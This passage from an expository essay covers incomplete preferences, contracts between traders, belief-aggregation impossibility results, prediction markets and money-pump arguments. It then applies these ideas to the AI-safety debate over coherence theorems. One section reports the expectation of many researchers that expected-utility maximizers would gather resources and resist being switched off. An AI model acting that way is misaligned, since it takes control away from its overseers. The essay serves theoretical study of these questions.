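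Thornley argues, as does Petersen in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that a single agent that can look ahead doesn't need a contract, because it can plan its trades without completing its preferences. Two people who can look ahead may still need one, because they may not be able to rely on each other to follow a plan.

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza. They know that someone will offer to swap it for an anchovy pizza, and that someone else will then offer to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would both gain from accepting the two offers. But John foresees that David will refuse to give up the anchovy, so John vetoes the first swap. However far ahead they look, they keep the mushroom pizza unless David can make a binding promise to accept the second swap.

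### Promises that are worth breaking

In Soares's million-dollar example, the promise is easy to keep because it costs the loser only a dollar. Suppose the loser had to pay $400,000 instead. Agreeing in advance would still be worth $300,000 on average to each trader. But if Alice wins, Bob has to give up $400,000 for nothing in return. He would be better off breaking his promise, and if Alice expects this, she has no reason to make one herself. Soares answers that agents with a better decision theory would keep such agreements without enforcement. Other traders need some form of enforcement.

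Promises that depend on other promises can help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads both players to cooperate. If one player commits to cooperating, the other still does better by defecting. Conditional commitments, of the form "I will cooperate if you have committed to cooperate", avoid this problem. But the players have to reveal their strategies, or their source code if they are programs, which may be impractical.

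Contracts also take time and money to write. John and David's contract is worth 0.125 to each of them, so they won't write it if the time and money it takes are worth more to them than that.

Even when contracts are easy to write, people may leave things out on purpose. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, observe that contracts often fail to mention events that the parties could easily foresee and describe. They suggest that including an event leaves less to argue about if it happens, but that if something else happens, the agreed terms become a reference point that can make the new negotiation harder. John and David, for instance, might settle on a probability of ⅓ for anchovy and then argue about whether the same figure should apply to olives. If Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart are right, traders may prefer to leave some of the group's preferences incomplete.

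### When the traders don't know each other's tastes

John and David know each other's utilities. Traders usually don't, and they have a reason to mislead each other about them.

Suppose Alice has a mushroom that Bob might buy with peppers. Each of them values it at between 0 and 10 peppers, with every value equally likely, and knows only their own value. If the mushroom always went to whoever valued it more, their combined gain would average about 1.67 peppers.

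To achieve this, they need a rule that gives them no reason to lie about their values. If Bob's report affected his price, he would understate his value. He can pay the lowest value he could have reported and still got the mushroom, which is Alice's value. For the same reason, Alice should receive Bob's value. If she values the mushroom at 2 peppers and he values it at 6, Bob pays 2, Alice receives 6, and someone else has to supply the other 4.

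Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if either person might value the item more, no rule can always produce the efficient outcome, give both people reason to take part and answer honestly, and work without a subsidy. As *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains, each person has to earn enough from an honest answer to make it worthwhile. The gains from trade don't cover the total they would both have to earn.

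In the mushroom example, the best rule without a subsidy allows a sale only if Bob's value is at least 2.5 peppers above Alice's. Their average gain is then about 1.41 peppers, or 84% of what was possible. The loss can be larger in other cases, but according to *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007), it is at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

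A market for a single item can avoid the problem by taking the price from outside, so that nobody can gain by misleading anyone about the price, and aiming only to make every trade that benefits both people at that price. But *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility returns when people trade several units or several kinds of goods, as Alice and Bob do with peppers and mushrooms.

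The theorem depends on Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumption that utility is linear in money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* describes natural cases without this assumption in which fully efficient trade is possible.

John and David's contract also avoids most of the difficulty. With the utilities in the table, John gains if David gives up his veto with a probability above ⅙, and David gains if the probability is below ⅔. If John hated anchovy more, he would demand a higher probability, but never more than ⅓. If David loved anchovy more, he would insist on a lower one, but never less than ⅓. So a probability of ⅓ is good for both no matter how strongly they feel, because it leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged. They only need to know that both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Alice and Bob have no such shared preference, so they can't tell whether any sale would benefit both until they know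 how much each values the mushroom.

### Choices that can't be undone

Suppose the pizza shop will add anchovies but never remove them, so nobody ever offers John and David pepperoni in exchange for anchovy. David's promise is then worthless to John, and John would lose 0.125 on average by giving up his own veto, so he won't sign the contract.

John and David's preferences stay strongly incomplete, but they haven't missed any improvement the contract could have brought. You could complete their preferences on paper by ranking pepperoni above anchovy, but this would make no observable difference, so they have no motive to do it.

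Irreversible choices don't always cause this problem. In the earlier example, John and David got only one offer, so whatever they accepted was final. The contract still helped them because it balanced a loss of mushroom in some cases against a loss of anchovy in others. The contract fails only if one of the two kinds of offer never comes. But irreversibility makes a promise harder to enforce, because someone who is about to lose something for good can't be repaid with a favour later.

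### Which contract to sign

Any probability between ⅙ and ⅔ makes both John and David better off, and none of these contracts is better than another for both. At ⅙, David gets the entire gain, and at ⅔, John does. They have to choose one, but their utility functions don't determine which, because the units of one person's utility can't be compared with the other's.

Soares accepted that traders need something more, such as shared ideas of fairness. One of his suggestions is that each person should get a result halfway between their best and worst deals, which doesn't depend on the units. For John and David, this gives a probability of 5/12, with a gain of about 0.19 for John and 0.09 for David. The original contract, with a probability of ⅓, gives them 0.125 each and can also be justified, because it leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged. John would do better under the halfway rule and David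 under the original contract, so they may end up arguing about which principle is fairer.

If neither gives way, they keep their vetoes and both lose out. Wentworth and Lorell write that once the members can make any contract they like, only a breakdown in bargaining could leave the group with a strategy worse than another available to it. But bargaining does break down, and someone known to walk away from poor offers may get better ones, so refusing this contract can be part of a sensible strategy.

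One proposal is to make breakdowns less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, studies *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off whatever strategies they started with, and they don't require agreement about fairness. For example, John and David might agree to use the ⅓ contract if their talks fail, but keep bargaining exactly as if failure meant no contract. The center warns that the parties may not adopt such an arrangement, because they may already have made commitments that rule it out or may undermine each other's reasons to agree to it.

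### Why economists aren't rich

Most economists say that real markets have no representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if a market's preferences are incomplete in the way John and David's are, its members would gain from a contract, and a third party could charge for arranging it. They end by asking why the economists aren't rich yet. They think either the model of a single maximizer holds in the real world or someone could make money by arranging such contracts.

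Economists usually mean something narrower by a representative agent, and a market can fail their tests even if its members have signed every worthwhile contract.

A third possibility is that someone makes the money and the market's preferences remain incomplete. In the example where Alice might sell Bob a mushroom, a profit-maximizing broker will arrange a sale only if Bob values the mushroom at least 5 peppers more than Alice does. The broker earns about 0.42 peppers on average, but half of the possible gain from trade is lost. Arranging every worthwhile sale would require a subsidy, so the broker has no reason to do it.

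Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people, and then marketing them. Insurers already make money this way, but some of the contracts still missing would be hard to sell. For example, a company that wanted to insure couples against shifts in their bargaining power would have to work out who decides what in each marriage, stop the partners from misreporting it, and find a court that would enforce the policy.

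## Traders who disagree about probabilities

John and David's contract worked because they agreed on how likely each offer was. If John instead puts the chance of an anchovy offer at ¾ and the chance of a pepperoni offer at ¼, while David believes the reverse, no lottery satisfies them both. John expects to lose a lot of mushroom, so he'll sign only if David gives up his veto more than one and a half times as often as John does. David expects to lose a lot of anchovy, so he'll sign only if he gives up his veto less than two-thirds as often as John does.

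Wentworth and Lorell mention this problem in *Why Not Subagents?* and suggest that bets or insurance might make the argument work again, since people who disagree can gain by betting with each other. Bets do help, but the resulting group is an odd kind of maximizer.

### Prices as probabilities

Arbitrage like that on Polymarket keeps the prices of related bets consistent. If three candidates are running for office, and a share in each pays $1 if that candidate wins, the three prices must add up to $1, or traders could profit by buying or selling the whole set. A share that pays $1 if either of the first two candidates wins must cost as much as their two shares together.

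Prices in dollars therefore follow the rules of probability. They lie between 0 and 1, the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B when the two are mutually exclusive, and something certain costs 1. But these prices may not match the probabilities that anyone believes.

For example, two identical farmers both think that the chance of a drought is 50%. Together they will have $100 if there is a drought and $200 if there isn't, and each has logarithmic utility for money. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to a farmer with $50 as to one with $100, so the price of a dollar to be paid in a drought is about 67 cents, and the price of a dollar to be paid in a normal year is about 33 cents. The first price is higher because the farmers will have less money in a drought, but an observer might conclude that they think a drought is twice as likely as not.

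### A market that learns by Bayes' rule

This complication disappears if the traders only bet with each other, because their total wealth is then the same whatever happens. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied such a market. Their traders have logarithmic utility, which gamblers know as Kelly betting because it leads to the fastest long-run growth of wealth. If a share costs m and a trader thinks the event has probability p, the trader bets this fraction of their wealth on it:

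(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is below m, the trader bets (m − p) / m against it instead. The bets on the two sides balance when the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth:

price = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here w₁ is the first trader's share of total wealth, and so on.

Suppose Fiona and George have $50 each. Fiona gives an event a probability of 0.8, and George gives it 0.4, so the price is 60 cents. Fiona spends half her money on about 41.7 shares. George spends a third of his on the same number of opposing shares, which cost 40 cents each and pay if the event doesn't occur.

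| | Fiona | George | Price of a share in the next such event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | $50 | $50 | 60 cents |
| If the event occurs | $66.67 | $33.33 | 66.7 cents |
| If it doesn't | $25 | $75 | 50 cents |

After placing these bets, both would value one more share at 60 cents. Fiona still thinks the event is likely, but she will be much richer if it occurs, so another dollar would add less to her utility in that case.

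The price moves just as the beliefs of one sensible person would. Imagine an observer who thinks that either Fiona or George has the right probability, and gives each an even chance. If the event occurs, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that Fiona is right:

(½ × 0.8) / (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4) = ⅔

This is also Fiona's new share of the wealth. Neither she nor George has changed their mind, but the market's probabilities have updated because money has moved from one to the other.

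Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated the process with 100 traders who had random, fixed beliefs. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds. By then, traders who gave the event a probability of around ⅔ held most of the wealth, and the distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with no idea of the probability.

They also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses. They score each forecast by its *log loss*, the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The market's total loss exceeds trader i's by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For Fiona and George, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many rounds they play. If the market's total loss is L and the trader's is Lᵢ, the trader's final share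 of the wealth is wᵢ times e to the power L − Lᵢ. The bound follows because this share can't exceed 1.

Fiona and George are in much the same position as Alice and Bob. "A dollar if the event occurs" and "a dollar if it doesn't" are like two goods, such as peppers and mushrooms, and a trader's beliefs are like tastes. The price again depends on who has the money, but here the distribution of wealth serves as a memory of who has predicted well. A single Bayesian also needs a memory, so this kind of hidden state is no reason to deny that the market acts as one agent.

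The result depends on the traders not learning from the price. If Fiona treated the price as evidence of what George knows, she would move her own estimate towards it. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that traders who bet only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount behave as if they had moved their estimates in this way. Recent events then have more weight in the price, and in a simulation where traders bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled.

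### When beliefs and tastes both differ

Fiona and George have the same logarithmic utility for money. People are much harder to combine into one maximizer if their tastes differ as well as their beliefs.

When everyone agrees on the probabilities, economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem applies. If the group and all its members maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

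Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, looked for a procedure that would still work when people disagree about probabilities. They made four assumptions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values.
- If all the members share a belief, the group adopts it.
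- The group maximizes expected utility.
- Its choices are always Pareto-efficient, by the members' own expectations.

They proved that every such procedure takes the group's beliefs from a single member, whom they call a dictator.

In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish found that a similar problem arises without the first assumption, when a group can let beliefs and values influence each other. If two expected-utility maximizers differ in both beliefs and utilities, no other maximizer shares every preference they have in common, so none can serve as a compromise between them. Relatedly, Nau notes that the set of probability and utility pairs that fit someone's incomplete preferences can fall into disconnected pieces.

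Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the result to larger groups. He assumed that no member's beliefs or utilities are a weighted combination of the others'. If the group must agree with its members whenever they are unanimous, it has to adopt one member's preferences. If it must also prefer any option that some members prefer and none opposes, no solution exists.

The pizza committee shows why. Suppose the pepperoni lover thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and the mushroom lover thinks there is a 40% chance. The committee has to choose a plan, which says what to order if it rains and what to order if it stays dry. Harsanyi's argument still applies to whole plans, so a committee that respects unanimity must rank them by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. With equal weights, each possible order adds this much to the sum:

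| | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| If it rains | ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 | ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| If it stays dry | ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 | ½ × 0.6 = 0.3 |

For a single expected-utility maximizer, each number in the table would be the probability of the weather times the utility of the pizza, so the ratio of the top row to the bottom row would be the same in both columns. But the pepperoni column implies an 80% chance of rain, and the mushroom column 40%. Changing the members' weights doesn't help, because it multiplies a whole column by the same number. The contradiction goes away only if one member's weight is zero, which makes the other a dictator.

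A dictator doesn't satisfy the stronger condition. The pepperoni lover doesn't care whether the committee orders mushroom or plain cheese. A committee that copied the pepperoni lover would therefore be indifferent too, even though the mushroom lover prefers mushroom and nobody objects.

The same argument works for other tastes. In the terms used earlier for families, a single maximizer's table has rank 1, while the sum of two members' tables has rank 2 unless they have the same beliefs or the same tastes.

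Averaging the members' probabilities and utilities also fails. A committee that put the chance of rain at 60% and valued each topping at ½ would be indifferent between two plans: pepperoni if it rains and mushroom if it's dry, or the reverse. But both members prefer the first plan, which gives them expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, while the second gives them 0.2 and 0.4.

The paradox can be avoided if the value of a pizza can depend on the weather. The table then fits someone who thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and who values pepperoni at 0.8 in the rain and 0.2 when it's dry, and mushroom at 0.4 in the rain and 0.6 when it's dry. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that allowing this without restriction removes the paradox. But the table would fit just as well if the person thought rain was 90% likely and had different utilities, so the group no longer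 has any definite beliefs. Mongin considers this too large a concession. When he adds enough structure to identify the probabilities, impossibility results return, though they need stronger assumptions and cover only some of the possible states.

The more detailed description fits the group's choices but is less useful for predicting what the group will do in a new situation. The same was true when Soares replaced totals with allocations.

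### Whether unanimity deserves respect

All these results assume that a group should do what its members unanimously want. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, question this with the example of two gentlemen who are thinking of fighting a duel. For each of them, winning has a utility of 1, not fighting has 0, and losing, which is fatal, has −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, his expected utility from the duel is

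0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1

so both want to fight. But their chances of winning can't add up to 170%, so at least one of them is wrong. If we average their utilities, the duel is worth −2 whoever wins, and a group that used the average would prefer no duel whatever it believed.

Gilboa and colleagues use Mongin's term *spurious unanimity* for this kind of agreement. The gentlemen agree about what to do only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite tastes. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require a group to follow its members' unanimous indifference only when they agree on the probabilities involved. They prove that such a group can maximize a single utility function without a dictator. It uses a weighted combination of the members' utilities and a weighted combination of their probabilities.

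*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects to even this weaker condition, on the grounds that people may agree on a probability only because they haven't shared what they know. Suppose exactly one of three suspects, Xavier, Yolanda and Zack, is guilty. One detective has ruled out Zack and another has ruled out Yolanda, so each gives Xavier a 50% chance of being guilty. Both would refuse to pay 60 cents for a share that pays $1 if Xavier is guilty. If they compared notes, they would know he is guilty, and both would buy it.

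Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give a reason to treat bets differently from other trades. Alice gives Bob mushrooms for peppers because of their tastes, which can't be mistaken, but when people trade because they hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken. Their test approves a change only if everyone prefers it and some shared belief would justify it for each of them. The duel fails this test because it is justified for the first gentleman only if his chance of winning is at least 5/6, and for the second only if that chance is at most 1/6.

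This seems a good reason for a government to ignore some unanimous wishes. But the impossibility results are still relevant to markets, because nobody in a market has the job of ignoring such wishes. Two traders who both want to bet will do so unless someone stops them.

### Contracts that reward good predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows what an efficient contract would look like when traders disagree about probabilities but can write any contract they like. In the example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the color.

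If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob get 20 each. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. So they both prefer the second arrangement, which is a bet on the color.

A robot that maximized a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights could not carry out this bet. If Alice's weight was between ⅓ and ⅔, the robot would cut the cake in half whatever the color. If it was higher, she would always get everything, and if it was lower, Bob would. (Critch also checks the borderline weights, where the robot is indifferent between two divisions, and finds that they don't help.)

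Critch proved that the robot's policy is Pareto-efficient if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum in which it judges each person's expected utility by that person's own beliefs and adjusts the weights as it goes along:

current weightᵢ = starting weightᵢ × Pᵢ(observations so far)

Here Pᵢ is the probability that person i would have assigned to the robot's observations, given its actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, her weight becomes nine times his. Giving her the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while cutting it in half scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200.

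After the event occurs, the formula gives Fiona a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and George a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The ratio is 2 to 1, the same as the ratio of their wealth after the bet. Traders with logarithmic utility can therefore get the same result by betting as they would from the robot under Critch's contract.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes the efficient policy as the best solution to a single decision problem, which begins with an imaginary coin flip whose result is hidden from the robot. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts; if it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. A red cake is evidence that the coin landed heads, so a robot that follows Bayes' rule will give more weight to Alice after seeing one. The robot maximizes expected utility, but it is uncertain about whose utility counts as well as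 how the world works.

So the claim that contracts give a group one fixed utility function is right when the members agree about probabilities, because the two probabilities in the formula are then always equal and the members' relative weights stay the same. When they disagree, the contract still fixes a policy in advance, but that policy changes the weights on their utilities as evidence comes in. If the event that Fiona thinks likely occurs five times in a row, her weight will be 32 times George's, and the pair will act almost entirely on her preferences.

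The formula also shows that no contract about their pizza, with or without a bet, would make both John and David better off by their own expectations, even though their preferences are strongly incomplete in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. With equal starting weights, if the offer is anchovy, which John expected, his weight becomes three times David's. Swapping mushroom for anchovy lowers John's utility by 1 and raises David's by 2, so the weighted sum changes by 3 × (−1) + 2 = −1. If the offer is pepperoni, David's weight is three times John's, and swapping anchovy for pepperoni also changes the sum by 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1. They should refuse in both cases, as they already do. They could gain from a bet only if they had something else to stake, such as money or tomorrow's pizza.

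Critch's theorem also makes the strong assumption that the people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice suspects that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should try to learn it before betting against him. The earlier problems of honest reporting and bargaining remain, since the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. The cake bet would also fail the no-betting test, because no single probability of red makes it acceptable to both people. Alice needs the probability to be at least ⅔, and Bob needs it to be at most ⅓.

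### Logical induction

Traders can also disagree about mathematics. A Bayesian is supposed to give every theorem a probability of 1, but nobody can do this, because finding proofs takes time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each day, the system posts a price for a share in each statement on a growing list. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares based on the prices. To set the prices, the system simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined profit would be tiny at most, however the unsettled statements turn out.

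The system is inexploitable, meaning that no efficiently computable trader can have potential winnings that grow without limit while its potential losses stay limited. A trader is efficiently computable, roughly, if the time its program needs doesn't grow too quickly from one day to the next.

In one way this is weaker than being impossible to money-pump. On a given day, the prices of a statement and its negation might add up to 95 cents, and a trader could buy both for a guaranteed profit of 5 cents. The system only has to prevent efficient traders from making unlimited profits.

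In another way it is stronger, because it also covers traders who win by predicting well. Fiona and George's prices never allow a certain profit. But if the event happens half the time, an outsider who knows this could join their market with 1% of the total wealth, bet as they do, and eventually own nearly all the wealth.

Wentworth argued in 2019 that any system inexploitable in this sense can be read as a market. For example, an ordinary Bayesian choosing between several hypotheses can be read as a market in which each hypothesis has a trader with logarithmic utility and starting wealth proportional to the hypothesis's initial probability. The market's prices then always match the Bayesian's beliefs. As with committees, being able to read a system this way doesn't show that the traders exist. The traders in logical induction also all want the same thing, shares that pay off, so the result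 concerns how a system forms beliefs and leaves open how a group with different tastes would choose between peppers and mushrooms.

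## What the market example shows about coherence theorems

Wentworth offered his market as a counterexample to an argument that AI safety researchers had been using for about fifteen years by 2023. The argument's first premise is that, according to coherence theorems, any agent whose choices don't fit expected-utility maximization is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy. Its second premise is that advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies, and its conclusion is that they will act like expected-utility maximizers. Many of these researchers expect such maximizers to gather resources and resist being switched off.

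A market without contracts refutes only part of the coherence argument. It can't be money-pumped and has no utility function, so an agent can be safe from money pumps without being a maximizer. But such a market passes up guaranteed gains, which is also a dominated strategy. Refuting the whole argument would require an agent that has preferential gaps but neither accepts guaranteed losses nor passes up guaranteed gains.

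### What the theorems assume

Thornley reviewed the results cited as coherence theorems and concluded that none supports the argument. Several, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Leonard Savage's theorem, don't involve losses at all. Savage's theorem differs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem mainly in deriving the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

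Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. But these arguments restrict only beliefs, so someone whose beliefs follow those rules can still leave the Fabergé egg and the wedding album unranked.

The *complete class theorem* comes closest. It covers agents that choose a policy, meaning an action for each thing they might observe, without knowing what circumstances they are in. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, all above zero. The proof uses a separating line like the one that produced Alice's and Bob's weights, with circumstances in place of people and probabilities in place of weights. But drawing that line requires a number for how good each policy's result is in each circumstance. An agent with gaps in its preferences has no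 such numbers, so the theorem assumes the completeness that the argument is meant to establish.

Yudkowsky replied that he could fill in the missing preferences himself. Whenever an agent doesn't rank two goods, he would swap one for the other in whichever direction helped his money pump, and an agent with no preference should have no objection. He also compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing, and asked for a concrete series of choices that was incoherent without being dominated. Thornley answered that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, which is a complete ranking. An agent with incomplete preferences does want things, since it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and it can be as capable as you like.

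Yudkowsky's swap works only on an agent that will take either of two unranked options, so it can fail on a market. A market doesn't rank Alice holding the crate against Bob holding it, but Alice would object if anyone tried to take the crate from her. When a market leaves two options unranked, somebody would veto the swap in each direction.

### The pumps, node by node

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such an agent. Suppose someone holds the egg and a dollar, and knows in advance which offers are coming.

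1. At the first node, they can keep the egg and the dollar or swap both for the album.
2. If they swap, they reach a second node, where they can keep the album or swap it for the egg alone.

They don't rank the album against the egg, with or without the dollar, so neither swap goes against their preferences. If they make both swaps, they lose a dollar. Someone who tossed a fair coin at each node would lose the dollar a quarter of the time.

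A second pump exploits agents who refuse any swap they don't prefer. The person now starts with only the egg. At the first node they can swap it for the album, and at the second they can swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If they refuse the first swap because they don't prefer the album, they never reach the second and miss out on the dollar. Wentworth's market behaves the same way because it trades only when nobody objects. This rule protects it from the first pump but makes it forgo the dollar in the second.

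Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a money pump that can run forever. An agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again. Every step is permissible because the agent prefers B+ to B but doesn't rank A against either. After a hundred rounds it has paid ten dollars. The paper suggests that agents might escape by committing to plans or taking their past decisions into account, but it doesn't resolve the problem.

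Gustafsson (2022) thinks pumps like these show that incomplete preferences are irrational. His book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends each axiom of expected utility with money pumps, although for continuity he finds only something close to one. Completeness matters most because his arguments for the other three axioms assume it.

None of these pumps forces the agent to lose, because at every node it could make the harmless choice without going against any preference. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle. As one critic describes it, the agent should avoid a later choice that could leave it worse off if getting there can't leave it better off. The critic sees no reason to avoid that choice when the agent could go there and choose well.

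Gustafsson also argues against *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. He thinks it is irrational for your preference between two things to depend on the past. At the second node of Chang's pump, the person chooses between an album and an egg, which are the same objects whether or not a dollar once came with the egg.

Thornley doesn't try to settle whether this is irrational. The argument about AI is a prediction of what capable agents will do. If an agent can keep its dollar by remembering what it gave up, it doesn't need to change its preferences, whether or not its behaviour is irrational.

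### A rule that avoids both pumps

Thornley proposed such a rule in reply to Wentworth and Lorell and called it *Caprice*, after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for people with several probability functions. We can think of the agent as having a set of utility functions. It rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends with something that ranks at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

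| What the agent does with unranked options | First pump: could end with egg and dollar, album, or egg | Second pump: could end with egg, album, or egg and dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Takes either one at each node | May end with the egg alone | May end with the egg alone |
| Keeps what it has | Egg and dollar | Egg alone |
| Follows Caprice | Egg and dollar, or album | Album, or egg and dollar |

Caprice also stops the endless pump. After the agent pays ten cents for B+, swapping back to A would leave it worse off than when it started, with A and ten cents less, so it keeps B+.

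The rule never makes a far-sighted agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the rule excluded one option at the second node because it was worse than something the agent had turned down, and the only other option was worse still. By transitivity, both options would be worse than what the agent had turned down, so an agent that looked ahead would not have gone to that node. By contrast, an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid being money-pumped only by choosing, at some point, an option it likes less.

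A short-sighted agent can't use Caprice, because it doesn't know that a better offer is coming. Wentworth and Lorell's answer was that a designer or a training process could complete such an agent's preferences in advance. Thornley constructed a case where this achieves nothing. The agent first chooses between the egg and the album. Two situations are equally likely: in one, choosing the album leads to an offer of the egg and a dollar, and in the other, choosing the egg leads to an offer of the album and a dollar. If the agent picks the egg with probability p, its chance of a dominated result is

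½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

Committing the agent to the egg or to the album changes p but leaves the total chance at one half. If the first situation had a probability of 60%, committing to the album would reduce the chance to 40%. The agent has to look ahead to bring it to zero, and an agent that looks ahead can follow Caprice while keeping its preference gaps.

This undermines the idea that an agent with incomplete preferences is under pressure to complete them, because a far-sighted agent loses nothing by having them and a short-sighted agent never finds out what it missed. A designer who sees more than the agent does could still supply that pressure, but designers may have reasons to want the preferences incomplete.

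### What Petersen proved

Petersen developed a related rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, and proved how it performs. At each point the agent considers the plans still open to it and removes some of them:

- any plan that it likes less than another
- any plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has already removed
- any plan that is worse than an acceptable plan that was open to it earlier

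The agent may follow any plan that remains. The second step is needed because Petersen doesn't assume transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom, is indifferent between mushroom and onion, and has never compared pepperoni with onion. The first step rules out mushroom, and the second rules out onion too. The third step gives the agent a memory, which Chang's pump requires.

When the agent knows exactly which choices lie ahead, it can replan at every step and still never end up with something worse than it could have had. The plans it finds acceptable later are the ones it found acceptable at the start, except those it can no longer reach.

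The result also holds when there are chance events, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition fails in puzzles where someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction. Petersen proved that the condition is unnecessary if the agent works backwards, first settling what it would do at the last choice, then at the one before. Such an agent does need the third step, because without it backward reasoning can lead to a dominated outcome.

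The hardest case is an agent that hasn't imagined some of its later choices. Suppose someone is offered either the album or the egg plus a dollar, and takes the album. They then get an unexpected offer to swap the album for the egg alone. Under the rule, they must refuse, since they could have had the egg plus a dollar. From then on they will reliably keep the album, as if they preferred it to the egg, even though they don't rank the two. Petersen calls this effect of earlier choices *trammelling*.

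He showed that trammelling is limited, at least in decisions without chance events. If the new branches lead only to options that were already available, no trammelling occurs. If they add new options, the agent can always still choose the best option in each class, where a class is a set of options that the agent can compare with each other but not with any option outside it. For example, one class might hold the egg, another the album and a third a piano, each combined with various sums of money. With these three classes, the agent keeps a free choice between at least three options.

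This bound doesn't carry over to committees and markets, because their options don't sort into such classes. For instance, John and David both rank plain cheese below anchovy and below pepperoni, so cheese would have to share a class with each topping, but John and David as a pair don't rank anchovy against pepperoni. Similarly, Alice's and Bob's markets each rank above an allocation in which both traders have only crumbs. Another of Petersen's results does cover committees and markets, though it protects far fewer gaps. Under that result, the choice stays free whenever the available options are all unranked against one another and no option anywhere beats them.

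### Whether the agent completes its preferences at the first step

Wentworth objected that Petersen had moved all the trammelling to the first step. An agent that follows the rule picks one plan from those it finds acceptable, and from then on it behaves just as if it had complete preferences that favoured this plan. An outside observer cannot tell beforehand which preferences the agent will settle on.

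Petersen answered that choosing an option is not the same as preferring it. Suppose the agent chooses the album when it could have had the egg with a dollar. Offered the same menu tomorrow, it might take the egg with the dollar, so it can't have preferred the album. It can't have been indifferent either, because then it would always choose the album if a dollar were added to it, and it doesn't.

Petersen and Wentworth are describing different things. Wentworth cares about a single run, because in the world the agent runs only once, and you can usually find a utility function that fits everything it does in that run. If you could start the agent again a hundred times, no single function would fit all the runs. This matters to Petersen because it shows that the agent doesn't mind which acceptable plan it follows, and so has no reason to pay for one over another.

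### What a group cannot do alone

Caprice and Petersen's rule both assume a single planner. When such a planner has a gap in its preferences between two options, it loses nothing by its own standards whichever it chooses, so the plan only has to pick one. A gap in a group's preferences usually means that one member wants the first option and another wants the second, so following a plan requires somebody to accept a loss.

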